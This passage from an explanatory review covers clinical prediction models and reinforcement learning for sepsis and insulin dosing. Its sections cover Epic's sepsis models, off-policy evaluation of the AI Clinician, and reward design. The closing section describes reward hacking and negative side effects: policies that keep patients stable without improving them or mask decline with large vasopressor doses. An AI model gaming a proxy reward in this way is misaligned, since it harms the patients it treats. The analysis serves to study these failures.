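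Part of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan researchers had tested the model against different definitions of sepsis. But *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* found that Epic's prediction tools generally did worse, and varied more, in outside tests than in the company's own.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, uses gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds small decision trees one after another and fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones. The model trains on Sepsis-3 labels, and a hospital can train it on its own past patients. By August 2025, Epic said 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

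The 2026 study compared the two versions on the same patients, in 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When both were set to catch 60% of cases, the new version's positive predictive value was 13% to 26%, up from 7% to 14%. The new version was better at every site, but staff would still have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours.

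Clinicians could see the new model's alarms during that study, so an alarm might have prompted the cultures and antibiotics that then counted as sepsis, which would have made the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found no change in sepsis rates after the switch, so a large effect of this kind is less likely.

The evidence on early warning is also better than for the first version, though some of it is unclear. When Wong and colleagues counted only the time before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues likewise conclude that performance was not significantly lower before clinicians recognised sepsis. However, their AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first order for lactate, a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis. Their measure of precision improved in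 the same comparison, so the drop is hard to interpret.

### When the patients or the data change

Local training fits a model to a hospital's past patients, who may differ from its future ones. Challen and colleagues took their kidney example of distributional shift from Davis and colleagues, who trained several kinds of model to predict acute kidney injury that began in hospital. They trained the models on 2003 admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested them on admissions up to 2012. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that the AUROC stayed near 0.75, so the models still ranked patients about as well as before, but that they increasingly overestimated the risk as the incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

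A trained model's predictions reflect how common the disease was among the patients it was trained on. If the odds of kidney injury had since fallen equally for everyone, a patient whom the model gave a 10% risk would really have had a risk of about 8%. An alarm set at 10% would still go off for him, although his actual risk was below that threshold.

Alarms are also more often false when a disease is rarer, as in the example of the sepsis alarm on 1,000 patients. At the same sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 90%, the fall in kidney injury would raise the share of alarms that are false from 60% to 65%.

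The EuroSCORE model increasingly overestimated patients' risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared its predictions with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 it predicted that 5.6% of patients would die, and 4.1% did. In 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Patients had more of the risk factors in the formula by then, but surgery had become safer in ways the formula did not include.

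Changes in equipment and routines can also cause a shift. Challen and colleagues describe a model for eye scans that worked on images from one type of scanner but failed on those from another until its developers added a step to standardise the images. In *Validation is not enough*, which followed several clinical AI systems after release, worsening calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs, late data and changes in data availability than with changes in the patients. This association does not prove the cause, but it is consistent with the history of the amiodarone rule, which failed because of a new code. It also suggests that a model could deteriorate even while a hospital admits much the same patients, which is one reason to keep checking calibration after release.

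### Missing results

Epic's newer model gives reliable scores in a patient's first hour only if it has a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues discarded first-hour scores for patients without a count. They also had to exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour before a count was available. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. The threshold that detected 60% of Michigan's remaining cases therefore detected about 42% of all its sepsis cases.

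Showing no score in that first hour is safer than showing a low one, because a clinician who sees a low score can't tell whether the patient is at low risk or the software has too little data. Challen and colleagues describe this unsafe failure and propose that the system make no prediction when it has too little information.

Developers can fill some gaps in patient records with a likely value, but that value may be wrong. Dutta and colleagues treated a missing oxygen entry as room air. This is sensible if staff rarely write down that a patient needs no oxygen. But if a nurse gave a patient an oxygen mask and did not record it, the assumption would make the patient look healthier than she was.

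The researchers left other missing values for the algorithm to handle, and the fact that a value is missing can itself help predict risk. For example, a patient may have no lactate result because nobody suspected sepsis. If the hospital later tests everyone on arrival, the model loses that information, and its scores may shift even though patients are no healthier or sicker than before.

### What an explanation can show

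Some models are simple enough to check by hand. Epic's first model was a logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each input and converts the total into a risk. In an invented example, a patient's total starts at −3.5, a fast pulse adds 0.5 and an antibiotic order adds 1.5, giving −1.5, or a risk of 18%. Without the antibiotic order, the risk would be 5%.

That explanation is useful because it shows that most of the score comes from a decision the doctor has already made. Someone still has to compare predictions with outcomes to check whether 18% is correct. The explanation also doesn't show what to do, since cancelling the antibiotic would lower the score to 5% but could kill the patient.

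A simple formula can still be proprietary, as the first Epic model was. Its weaknesses became clear when researchers compared its scores with patients' outcomes. Nobody can follow the whole calculation in boosted trees or neural networks, even with full access. Software can estimate which inputs mattered most, for instance by changing them and recording how the output changes. For images, it can highlight the areas that contributed most. These methods can reveal a suspicious dependence on one input, but a wrong prediction can come with a plausible list of factors just as easily as a right one.

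### Whether alarms save lives

An accurate alarm helps patients only if staff respond and their response changes the outcome. The best-known study of this is a prospective study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), published in 2022. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Among the 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it flagged before anyone gave antibiotics, the researchers compared those whose alarm a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alarm nobody confirmed in that time. After adjustment for patients' presentation and severity of illness, the risk of dying in hospital was 18.7% lower in the group with prompt confirmation.

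The study compared patients whose alarms got a quick response with patients whose alarms got a slow one. All of them had an alarm, so the study did not compare care with and without TREWS. How quickly clinicians respond is not random, and *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates the study at serious risk of bias for this reason. Staff may respond sooner when the infection is obvious or when more of them are on duty, and either could affect survival.

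An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose confirming an alarm has no effect. On well-staffed shifts, 10% of 1,000 patients die, and clinicians confirm 80% of alarms promptly. On understaffed shifts, 20% of another 1,000 die, and clinicians confirm 40% promptly. Across both shifts, the death rate is 13.3% after prompt confirmation and 17.5% otherwise, so prompt confirmation appears to cut deaths by 24%. Statistical adjustment can remove this distortion only if the records capture its cause, and they may contain little information about how stretched a ward was.

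Random assignment would deal with this problem, but few studies have used it. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a trial at one centre in Thailand that assigned groups of patients to a machine-learning alert or to usual care. With the alert, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under usual care. By three hours, the difference was about 5.5 percentage points. This is better evidence that an alarm changes treatment than the TREWS comparison. The trial does not establish that fewer patients died, and the internal-medicine review found that the evidence on deaths still came from non-randomised studies. One of these reported a 17% relative fall in mortality after a hospital introduced a deep-learning alarm, compared with a statistical model's estimate of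 mortality without it.

### The clearance of a continuous sepsis monitor

On 12 May 2026, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared its sepsis monitor, which it called the first continuous sepsis monitor to be cleared. Citing the 2022 research, the company said patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on its alerts in time. It also claimed a sensitivity of 82% and said physicians confirmed one in three cases.

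The clearance was based on a different study, which had less favorable results. The FDA's record (2026), dated 30 April, includes the company's own summary of a test covering 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. About 3% of the encounters involved sepsis. Software first set aside patients who clearly did not have sepsis, and physicians then decided which of the others did. The monitor flagged 185 of the 233 encounters with sepsis, or 79.4%, within 24 hours of onset. It did not flag 89.5% of the encounters without sepsis.

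The monitor missed the stricter target that Bayesian had set for sensitivity. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval was 74.2%, and the target was above 80%. The FDA nonetheless accepted the evidence as a whole and found the monitor substantially equivalent to an earlier device, the Sepsis ImmunoScore. That device gives a single score for patients whom a clinician already suspects of having sepsis, while Bayesian's monitor repeatedly checks every adult patient in acute care.

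A patient can trigger several flags, and only 221 of the 1,895 flags (11.7%) were correct. The company's "one in three" figure is not comparable because it came from the earlier research and was based on confirmation by physicians. A flag could also count as correct if it came after sepsis had begun, so the 79.4% covers detection around the time of onset, not only advance warning.

Clearance under this procedure does not require proof that a device reduces deaths, and it does not show that the monitor learns in use. According to the monitor's entry in FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database, the agency did not pre-authorise any plan for future changes, although Bayesian Health describes its wider platform as "continuously learning".

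### Risk and the choice of treatment

Suppose two patients with sepsis each have a 30% risk of dying. One has lost a lot of fluid and would improve with a large infusion. The other has a weak heart, and the same infusion could fill his lungs with fluid. An accurate model gives them the same score even though they need different care.

Doctors disagree about how much fluid to give patients with sepsis. The US quality measure calls for 30 millilitres per kilogram of body weight in some patients, and Nguyen and colleagues describe growing criticism of giving everyone the same amount. Randomised trials that compared smaller and larger volumes after the initial fluids found no difference in deaths overall, which leaves open whether particular patients would do better with more or less fluid.

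A risk model can't show which treatment a patient should get, because its labels record what happened under the treatment each patient received. If very ill patients usually survived because they got intensive care, the model will predict a low risk of death for similar patients. A doctor who withheld intensive care because of that prediction would be withholding the treatment that kept the earlier patients alive. To recommend a treatment, a system has to estimate what would have happened to the same patient under a different one.

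## Learning treatments from outcomes: reinforcement learning since 2018

Reinforcement learning is meant to make that estimate for a series of treatments. In septic shock, sepsis lowers a patient's blood pressure so far that the organs may fail. The doctor has to decide repeatedly how much fluid to give and whether to add a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Each decision changes the patient's condition before the next one, and weeks may pass before anyone knows whether the patient will survive. Researchers have published many policies for decisions like these since 2018 but have tested very few on patients.

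### How an algorithm learns the value of a dose

Researchers usually describe the problem as a Markov decision process. At each time step the patient is in a state $s$, a summary of measurements such as blood pressure and heart rate. The doctor or the software takes an action $a$, such as giving a particular dose. The patient then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, called the transition probability, and the algorithm receives a reward $r$. A policy $\pi$ gives the action for each state, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward

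$$G=r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward of 100 fourteen steps away counts as about 87.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the current state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. If one patient's blood pressure is 60 and falling while another's is 60 and rising, a state that records only the current reading is the same for both.

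Q-learning, a common algorithm, keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward that follows if the patient gets action $a$ in state $s$ and the best available actions afterwards. After each step it adjusts the estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose the reward is +100 for survival, −100 for death and 0 for every earlier step. A patient in shock gets a low dose of vasopressor, which the algorithm currently values at 40 in her state. Four hours later she is in a better state, where the best action has a value of 60. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the target for the update is 0 + 0.99 × 60 = 59.4, and the estimate rises by a tenth of the difference, from 40 to 41.94. Only a patient's last step has a nonzero reward, but over thousands of patients these updates carry its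 effect back to the values of the first doses.

### Why medical systems learn from old records

A program learning a game can try a bad move, lose, and lower its estimate of that move's value. The equivalent in intensive care would be to give patients unusual doses and record whether they survive. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, note that nobody could justify those risks outside a formal trial. Most medical reinforcement learning is therefore offline, as *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) explains. An offline algorithm learns from a fixed set of records of what doctors did.

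An offline algorithm cannot test its estimates by trying treatments on new patients. Suppose survival earns a reward of 100 and death earns −100. In one state, 1,000 patients got a low dose and 80% of them survived, for an average reward of 60. Three others got a very high dose and all survived, for an average of 100. The algorithm selects the high dose because it has the higher average reward. But if the high dose really saved only 70% of such patients, all three would still survive about a third of the time. An algorithm that could try the high dose again would soon correct its estimate. Offline, the estimate stays too high, which also inflates the value of any earlier action that leads to this state.

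Developers respond by keeping the policy close to what doctors did, as Lim and colleagues did for heparin. Conservative Q-learning, for example, lowers the value estimates for actions that are poorly represented in the records. *The Evidence Ladder* cautions that such algorithms limit guesswork beyond the data but cannot recover a treatment effect that the data do not identify.

### The AI Clinician

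*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), applied reinforcement learning to treatment with fluids and vasopressors. The study used the records of 96,000 US intensive care patients with sepsis, according to Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. The developers trained their policy, the AI Clinician, on MIMIC-III, a public database from one Boston hospital, and tested it on eRI, a larger database from many hospitals.

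They divided each patient's record into four-hour steps, about 14 per patient, and grouped similar measurements into 750 states. The actions were combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (2026), which also uses MIMIC-III, describes the usual grid of 25 combinations, with five levels for each treatment. The lowest level is no treatment, and the other four divide the doses doctors gave into quarters.

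In Komorowski's 2018 paper, the goal was survival at 90 days, and a treatment's average return could range from −100 to +100. The developers estimated the transition probabilities from the records and then applied policy iteration rather than Q-learning. Policy iteration starts with any policy, calculates the value of every state under it, and switches each state to its best action. It repeats the last two steps until no switch brings an improvement.

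Compared with the doctors, the resulting policy recommended vasopressors for more patients, mostly at low doses, and recommended less fluid. The developers estimated that it would achieve a higher return than the doctors' treatment. In the eRI data, mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations.

The pattern in mortality is weak evidence. Doctors often give extreme doses to patients who are already close to death, so these patients' doses are far from any moderate recommendation. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues later acknowledged in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019) that the comparison also averaged the dose difference over the whole stay, so a patient who received a litre more than the policy recommended and later a litre less counted as having matched it.

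### Scoring a policy on patients who were treated differently

The claim that the AI Clinician would do better than doctors depends on off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a policy would perform from the records of patients treated under a different one. The developers used a form of importance sampling. This method gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. Patient $i$ gets the weight

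$$w_i=\prod_t\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where $\pi_e$ is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action at each step and $\pi_b$ is the probability that the doctors would. In weighted importance sampling, the estimated value of the policy is the weighted average of the patients' returns, $\sum w_iG_i/\sum w_i$.

Suppose a policy always recommends one particular dose, and doctors chose that dose half the time. Each match multiplies a patient's weight by 1/0.5 = 2, and a single mismatch reduces it to zero. With ten decisions per patient, about 1 record in 1,024 matches on all of them. A database of 10,000 stays yields about ten usable patients, each with a weight of 1,024. If eight of them survived, the estimated survival rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 44% to 97%. With 14 decisions, the typical number for the AI Clinician's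 patients, only 1 record in 16,384 would match.

Old records are most informative about policies that rarely depart from usual care, because far more of them match what the policy recommends. If doctors chose the recommended dose 90% of the time, about 3,500 of the 10,000 records would match at all ten decisions.

The weights also show how much evidence a result rests on, through the effective sample size

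$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}{\sum w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of patients when all patients are weighted equally and approaches 1 when one patient has nearly all the weight. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated treatment policies to prevent clots after a stroke, using 44,894 patients from a large registry. In one analysis, the effective sample size was about 94, or 0.21% of the patients, whereas a common rule of thumb is at least 10%. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), the effective sample size for one learned sepsis policy was 1.0 out of 500, so a single patient determined almost the entire estimate.

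Fitted Q-evaluation avoids vanishing weights by training a model to predict the total reward under the new policy, so it can use every record. But it has to extrapolate wherever the policy departs from what doctors did. Doubly robust estimation combines such a model with importance weights, as *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) does for sepsis. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) argues that fitted Q-evaluation can also score a policy higher for copying doctors' habits, even those that do not help the patient.

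### The objections and the developers' replies

In January 2019, Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, published guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare. Their main concerns were hidden confounding, rarely observed actions and weak evaluation. A month later, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) challenged the AI Clinician directly in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, and the system's developers replied in March.

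Hidden confounding occurs when doctors act on something the records do not contain. Take 100 patients in the same recorded state, half of whom look much worse at the bedside. Doctors give a vasopressor to 40 of the 50 who look worse and to 10 of the others. Suppose the drug has no effect, and that 40% of the patients who look worse die, compared with 10% of the rest. Then 17 of the 50 treated patients die (34%), and 8 of the 50 untreated patients (16%). An algorithm trained only on the recorded states learns that the drug more than doubles the risk of death and recommends withholding it. Importance sampling does not detect the error because it uses the same incomplete states.

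*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* traced the apparent benefit of its stroke policy to this kind of bias. Under the original reward, estimates from two off-policy evaluation methods differed by 0.055, over the study's limit of 0.02. After the researchers adjusted the reward for confounding, the difference fell to 0.007. This agreement is reassuring, but both methods would still be wrong if they lacked the same important measurement.

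On rarely observed actions, Komorowski and colleagues replied that they had allowed only treatments doctors chose relatively often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors had given the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. The restriction rules out the most extreme recommendations, but in the other 237 states doctors gave the recommended treatment 5% of the time or less. Even a treatment chosen 5% of the time soon becomes rare in a sequence, with two such choices in a row occurring in 1 patient in 400 and three in 1 in 8,000.

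The dispute over evaluation centred on a policy of giving no drugs. Jeter and colleagues found that weighted importance sampling usually scored this policy above the doctors' treatment. The developers replied that the method had discarded every patient who received a drug, so the score reflected only the healthiest patients. They argued that the AI Clinician could not have benefited in the same way because it recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave.

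This explains the strange result for the no-drug policy and confirms that the method can rank a plainly dangerous policy above ordinary care. The patients who match a policy that gives more vasopressors may also be unusual, though not because they went untreated, and the developers' reply does not rule this out.

They had a better answer to the criticism that their model fitted the data poorly. When they used it to simulate 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% of the real patients. The model therefore reproduced the death rate under usual care, but the simulation could not test whether its predictions were accurate for treatments the doctors did not give, and the claimed improvement depends on those treatments.

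Jeter and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the results also had problems. They used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. The developers objected that this selection left out one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a drug at all.

The two groups also disagreed about how to interpret advice that departs from usual care. Jeter and colleagues pointed out that nearly two-thirds of the patients never received a vasopressor and concluded that these patients did not need the AI Clinician's advice. The developers answered that Jeter and colleagues were assuming doctors' choices were correct, while the AI Clinician was meant to find better ones. They cited a newly published randomised trial in which earlier vasopressor treatment brought shock under control more often. That trial makes the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice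 more plausible, but it did not test the policy's doses. Without a trial, it is unclear whether a recommendation that few doctors followed is better than usual care or a mistake.

Komorowski and colleagues accepted that the system might have learned some wrong decisions and described it as "nowhere near ready as a medical device". They said it needed prospective testing before anyone used it in patient care.

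### What four-hour steps do to the data

The developers also conceded that four hours was a coarse time step. Frost and colleagues have since used insulin to show why this matters. Suppose a nurse measures a high blood glucose at 10:00 and raises the insulin rate at 10:15. If both events fall in a step from 8:00 to noon, the usual method pairs the new insulin rate with the glucose readings from the previous step. The high reading that prompted the increase then appears to follow it. Among real intensive-care patients, this reversal occurred in more than 70% of the pairs in which the glucose reading and insulin change fell in the same step. Averaging over a step also hid many episodes of dangerously low or high glucose.

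The researchers measured the consequences in a trial on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. They used a simulator that the FDA accepts in place of animal studies, and changed it so that decisions came at irregular intervals, as they do in a hospital. A simulated clinician generated the training records. The researchers trained three algorithms on the original records and on versions divided into regular time steps.

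Every policy trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original timing. But fitted Q-evaluation on the same four-hour data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the clinician's for policies that only matched the clinician or did worse. Its predictions on the original records were fairly accurate.

Decisions in the simulation came at random times, whereas real clinicians check more often on patients who are getting worse, so the size of the effect may differ in practice. The finding still matters for much of the field, because 43 of the 50 offline healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed used data divided into regular time steps. In sepsis research, the standard step is four hours.

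### When to start vasopressin

Two studies from 2025 narrowed the problem to a single drug and used hourly time steps. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked when doctors should add vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor. Each hour, the policy had two options, to start vasopressin or not. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, lactate, organ function and norepinephrine dose.

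The researchers developed the policy on 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. They tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and on 10,217 patients from 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States. In this outside group, the policy would have started vasopressin far more often than doctors did, and in milder cases.

| At the start of vasopressin | Doctors | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who receive it | 31% | 87% |
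| Median hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Median norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median organ failure score (0 to 24, higher is worse) | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The policy's estimated reward, calculated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than that of the doctors' decisions (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when doctors' actions agreed with the policy (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). Three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4, did worse than the doctors' decisions.

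OVISS has a larger and more varied test group than most studies of this kind, and the researchers looked for signs of confounding. One check tested whether agreement with the policy predicted something it could not affect, whether a death fell in an odd or an even hour, and found no clear association. The researchers also calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the lower mortality if it were linked to both agreement and death by a ratio of about 1.46. The data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors controlled it, and in septic shock either could plausibly matter that much.

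The result also depended on the researchers' choices. It was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps or weighted each part of the reward equally. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio became 0.91, with an interval that included no effect. Doctors and the policy also rarely agreed on when to start vasopressin. Of 2,362 patients for whom the policy recommended it and who received it at some point, only 338 (14%) got it in the recommended hour.

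OVISS did not test patient outcomes in a randomised trial, and Kalimouttou and colleagues say that use at the bedside would require one. The study supports running a trial of earlier vasopressin.

### Insulin after heart surgery

The stress of heart surgery often raises blood glucose, even in patients without diabetes. Insulin lowers it, but too much insulin can lower it dangerously. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) developed a policy called GLUCOSE that recommends an hourly insulin dose during the first day after surgery. It uses conservative Q-learning and estimates the whole range of possible returns, while ordinary Q-learning estimates only the average. The range matters because two doses with the same average return can carry very different risks of severely low glucose.

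The researchers trained the policy on 5,228 patients from the Boston hospital and tested it on 920 others from there and 649 from a multi-hospital database. They used fitted Q-evaluation to estimate how well the policy would perform. Importance sampling would not have worked because it relies on patients whose treatment matched the policy, and the Boston doctors gave exactly the recommended dose only 27% of the time. If matches in different hours were independent, about 3 patients in 100 trillion would receive the recommended dose every hour for 24 hours.

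The policy's estimated return at Boston was 0.0, compared with −1.29 for the doctors. In the outside group it was −0.63, compared with −1.02, so the policy's advantage fell from 1.29 to 0.39. One likely reason is that the researchers trained 200 models and chose the one that scored best on the Boston test patients, which inflates the Boston result. The outside result is fairer, although it covers few patients. The researchers excluded 4,838 others from that database because their drug dose records were unclear.

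Desman and colleagues also asked two endocrinologists to review the full record of each patient's day for 20 patients and write down the insulin doses they would have given. GLUCOSE used only the information available at each hour. For the ten Boston patients, its doses differed from the endocrinologists' by an average of 0.90 units, compared with 1.97 units for the doses the patients actually received. For the ten outside patients, the figures were 1.90 and 2.24 units. Two intensive-care specialists, who did not know where each set of doses came from, rated those from GLUCOSE as at least as safe and effective as the doses proposed by clinicians.

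This is useful evidence that the doses are sensible, because it does not depend on fitted Q-evaluation. But the 20 patients did not receive those doses, so no one knows what their glucose would have been. Like OVISS, GLUCOSE has not been tested in a randomised trial of patient outcomes. Its developers propose running it in shadow mode before testing it in a trial.

### Tests with doctors and patients

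Even a good policy affects patients through the doctors who read its advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, using a system that recommends fluids and vasopressors. The system uses the records of similar patients to predict the risk of death under twelve treatment plans, then recommends the plan with the lowest predicted risk. Although it does not use reinforcement learning, the researchers evaluated it with weighted importance sampling, as the developers of the AI Clinician and OVISS had done with their systems.

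Across 6,928 past patients, the system's recommendations scored significantly higher on average than the doctors' decisions. The advantage disappeared in complex cases, where plausible treatments varied widely and doctors were most likely to want help. In those cases, the system scored slightly below the doctors, although the difference was within the margin of error.

The researchers then gave 228 US critical-care physicians written descriptions of complex cases, for which a panel of five sepsis experts had already rated the possible treatments. The physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time with a single recommendation. If they had always followed the recommendation, they would have chosen an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. When the advice was poor, many chose a similar but better plan.

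The increase from 47.1% to 56.3% was not statistically significant, and the experiment did not affect any patient's care. Even so, it shows a limitation of off-policy evaluation, which assumes that doctors follow the policy's choices exactly. A system's actual effect on care could be better or worse than estimated, depending on what doctors do with its advice.

Insulin dosing is easier to test on patients than sepsis treatment because glucose responds within hours. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 149 patients with type 2 diabetes at three hospitals in China. For five days, software recommended the insulin doses for one group, and senior endocrinologists chose the doses for the other. Physicians reviewed each recommendation from the software on their morning rounds and adopted 752 of 760.

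Patients in the software group spent 76.4% of the time with glucose in the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, compared with 73.6% in the physician group. The difference was 2.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 8.0). The software met the trial's preset standard for being no worse than the physicians, which required the lower end of the interval to stay above −6. The trial did not show that the software was better. No patient in either group had severe hypoglycemia.

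Because physicians accepted almost every recommendation, the study tested the software's doses against those of experienced specialists. Its results are limited to five days on specialised wards, in patients with no severe infection or recent surgery. They also cannot count as evidence for reinforcement learning, because Ying and colleagues describe the system as machine learning and never mention reinforcement learning or a reward.

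Trials of reinforcement learning itself are scarce. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 offline studies published between 2016 and 2026, and only three included a prospective test on people, one of which concerned insulin for diabetes. Two others used a simulator, and the remaining 45 relied entirely on past records. Researchers have also tested reinforcement learning on decisions where a bad choice does far less harm than a badly chosen dose of vasopressor. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite the REINFORCE trial, which used it to personalise messages about taking medication.

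None of the sepsis studies that Frost and colleagues cite is among the three that included a prospective test. No published trial has yet measured the AI Clinician's effect on patients, though researchers later modified its reward to improve safety. In 2026, *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry* described clinical deployment of medical reinforcement learning as "far from reality".

Part of the reason is that a sepsis trial would have to be large. Between 28% and 43% of the patients in the OVISS test groups died in hospital. A trial with the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall in the death rate from 40% to 36% would need about 4,600 patients, whereas 149 were enough to compare glucose control over five days. Researchers could run a smaller trial by measuring blood pressure or lactate instead, but Komorowski and colleagues chose survival as their reward because treatments that improve such short-term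 measures have sometimes led to more deaths.

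## What goes wrong when a medical system pursues a reward

A reward based on survival is hard to game but also hard to learn from, because it comes only once per patient, often weeks late. Blood pressure readings and blood tests give results within hours, but a system can improve those results without helping the patient. Two of the long-term problems in the 2019 forecast, negative side effects and reward hacking, come largely from this difficulty in choosing a reward. A third, unsafe exploration, arises when a system learns by trying treatments on patients.

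### Why survival is a difficult reward

In *medR*, a study of reward design for intensive care, Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026) followed sepsis patients hour by hour from 24 hours before diagnosis to 48 hours after it. If the only reward is +100 for survival or −100 for death, all the decisions made over up to 72 hours receive the same score. Patients may survive poor treatment or die despite the best care, depending on how ill they are, so the outcome does not show which decisions helped.

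One dosing decision may change the risk of death only slightly, and an algorithm needs many records to detect such a small effect, just as a sepsis trial would need thousands of patients. Developers therefore often reward the algorithm for improving measures that change sooner, as well as for survival.

Measuring survival earlier shortens the delay before the reward but changes the goal. The AI Clinician's reward depended on survival at 90 days, while Xu and colleagues used survival to discharge from intensive care in their survival-only comparison. They argue that penalising a death 60 days after discharge could lead a policy to treat stabilising and discharging that patient as a mistake. Under their measure, however, a patient who leaves intensive care alive and dies the next day counts as a complete success.

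They then compared this survival-only reward with others. In sepsis, the survival-only policy scored an estimated −45, compared with −13 for a policy trained on changes in an organ failure score and −55 for the doctors. It also did worst among the learned policies for ventilator settings, but about as well as the best for dialysis doses. A language model generated the reward used to calculate all these scores, so they measure how well each policy satisfies another proxy, which may not match how many patients would live.

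### Negative side effects

A negative side effect is harm that the reward leaves out. The system achieves its intended result, but something else gets worse, as with the imagined ventilator that keeps oxygen levels up while damaging the lungs. Challen and colleagues also give a heparin example, in which keeping the aPTT in range takes such careful management of the infusion that the patient gets other drugs late.

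Xu and colleagues found signs of this problem in policies trained on records. Policies with the usual hand-designed rewards tended to recommend higher doses than policies whose reward included a penalty for treatment. Without that penalty, a policy can mask a patient's decline with intensive treatment, since a large dose of vasopressor may improve the next blood pressure reading even if it does damage later. The higher doses do not prove harm, because no patient received them.

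A similar problem occurs when a reward favors stability. Suppose a policy receives a patient's health score, from 0 to 1, as its reward every hour. Keeping a patient at 0.6 for 24 hours earns 14.4 points, while getting her to 0.9 and discharging her after ten hours earns at most 9. Xu and colleagues suspect that some policies learned to keep patients stable without improving them. Their remedy is to reward the change in the score, so that keeping the patient at 0.6 earns nothing and raising her from 0.6 to 0.9 earns 0.3.

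Developers can also add the missing harm to the reward. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (2023), which used simulated diabetes patients, rewarded time in the target glucose range and subtracted points for high glucose, low glucose and high insulin doses. It penalized high doses because too much insulin can lead to resistance, in which small doses no longer work.

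Someone has to decide how many points to deduct for each harm. If an hour of high glucose loses 1 point and an hour of low glucose loses 5, a policy that removes six high hours and adds one low hour scores one point higher, even if a doctor would refuse the trade. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) uses a second score that counts only low glucose, so a reduction in high glucose cannot hide an increase in low glucose.

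### Safety penalties for the AI Clinician

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, tested penalties on the AI Clinician. The team included some of the system's original developers. They used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards, which cover giving too little and too much of each treatment.

| Hazard | When it applies | How often clinicians did it |
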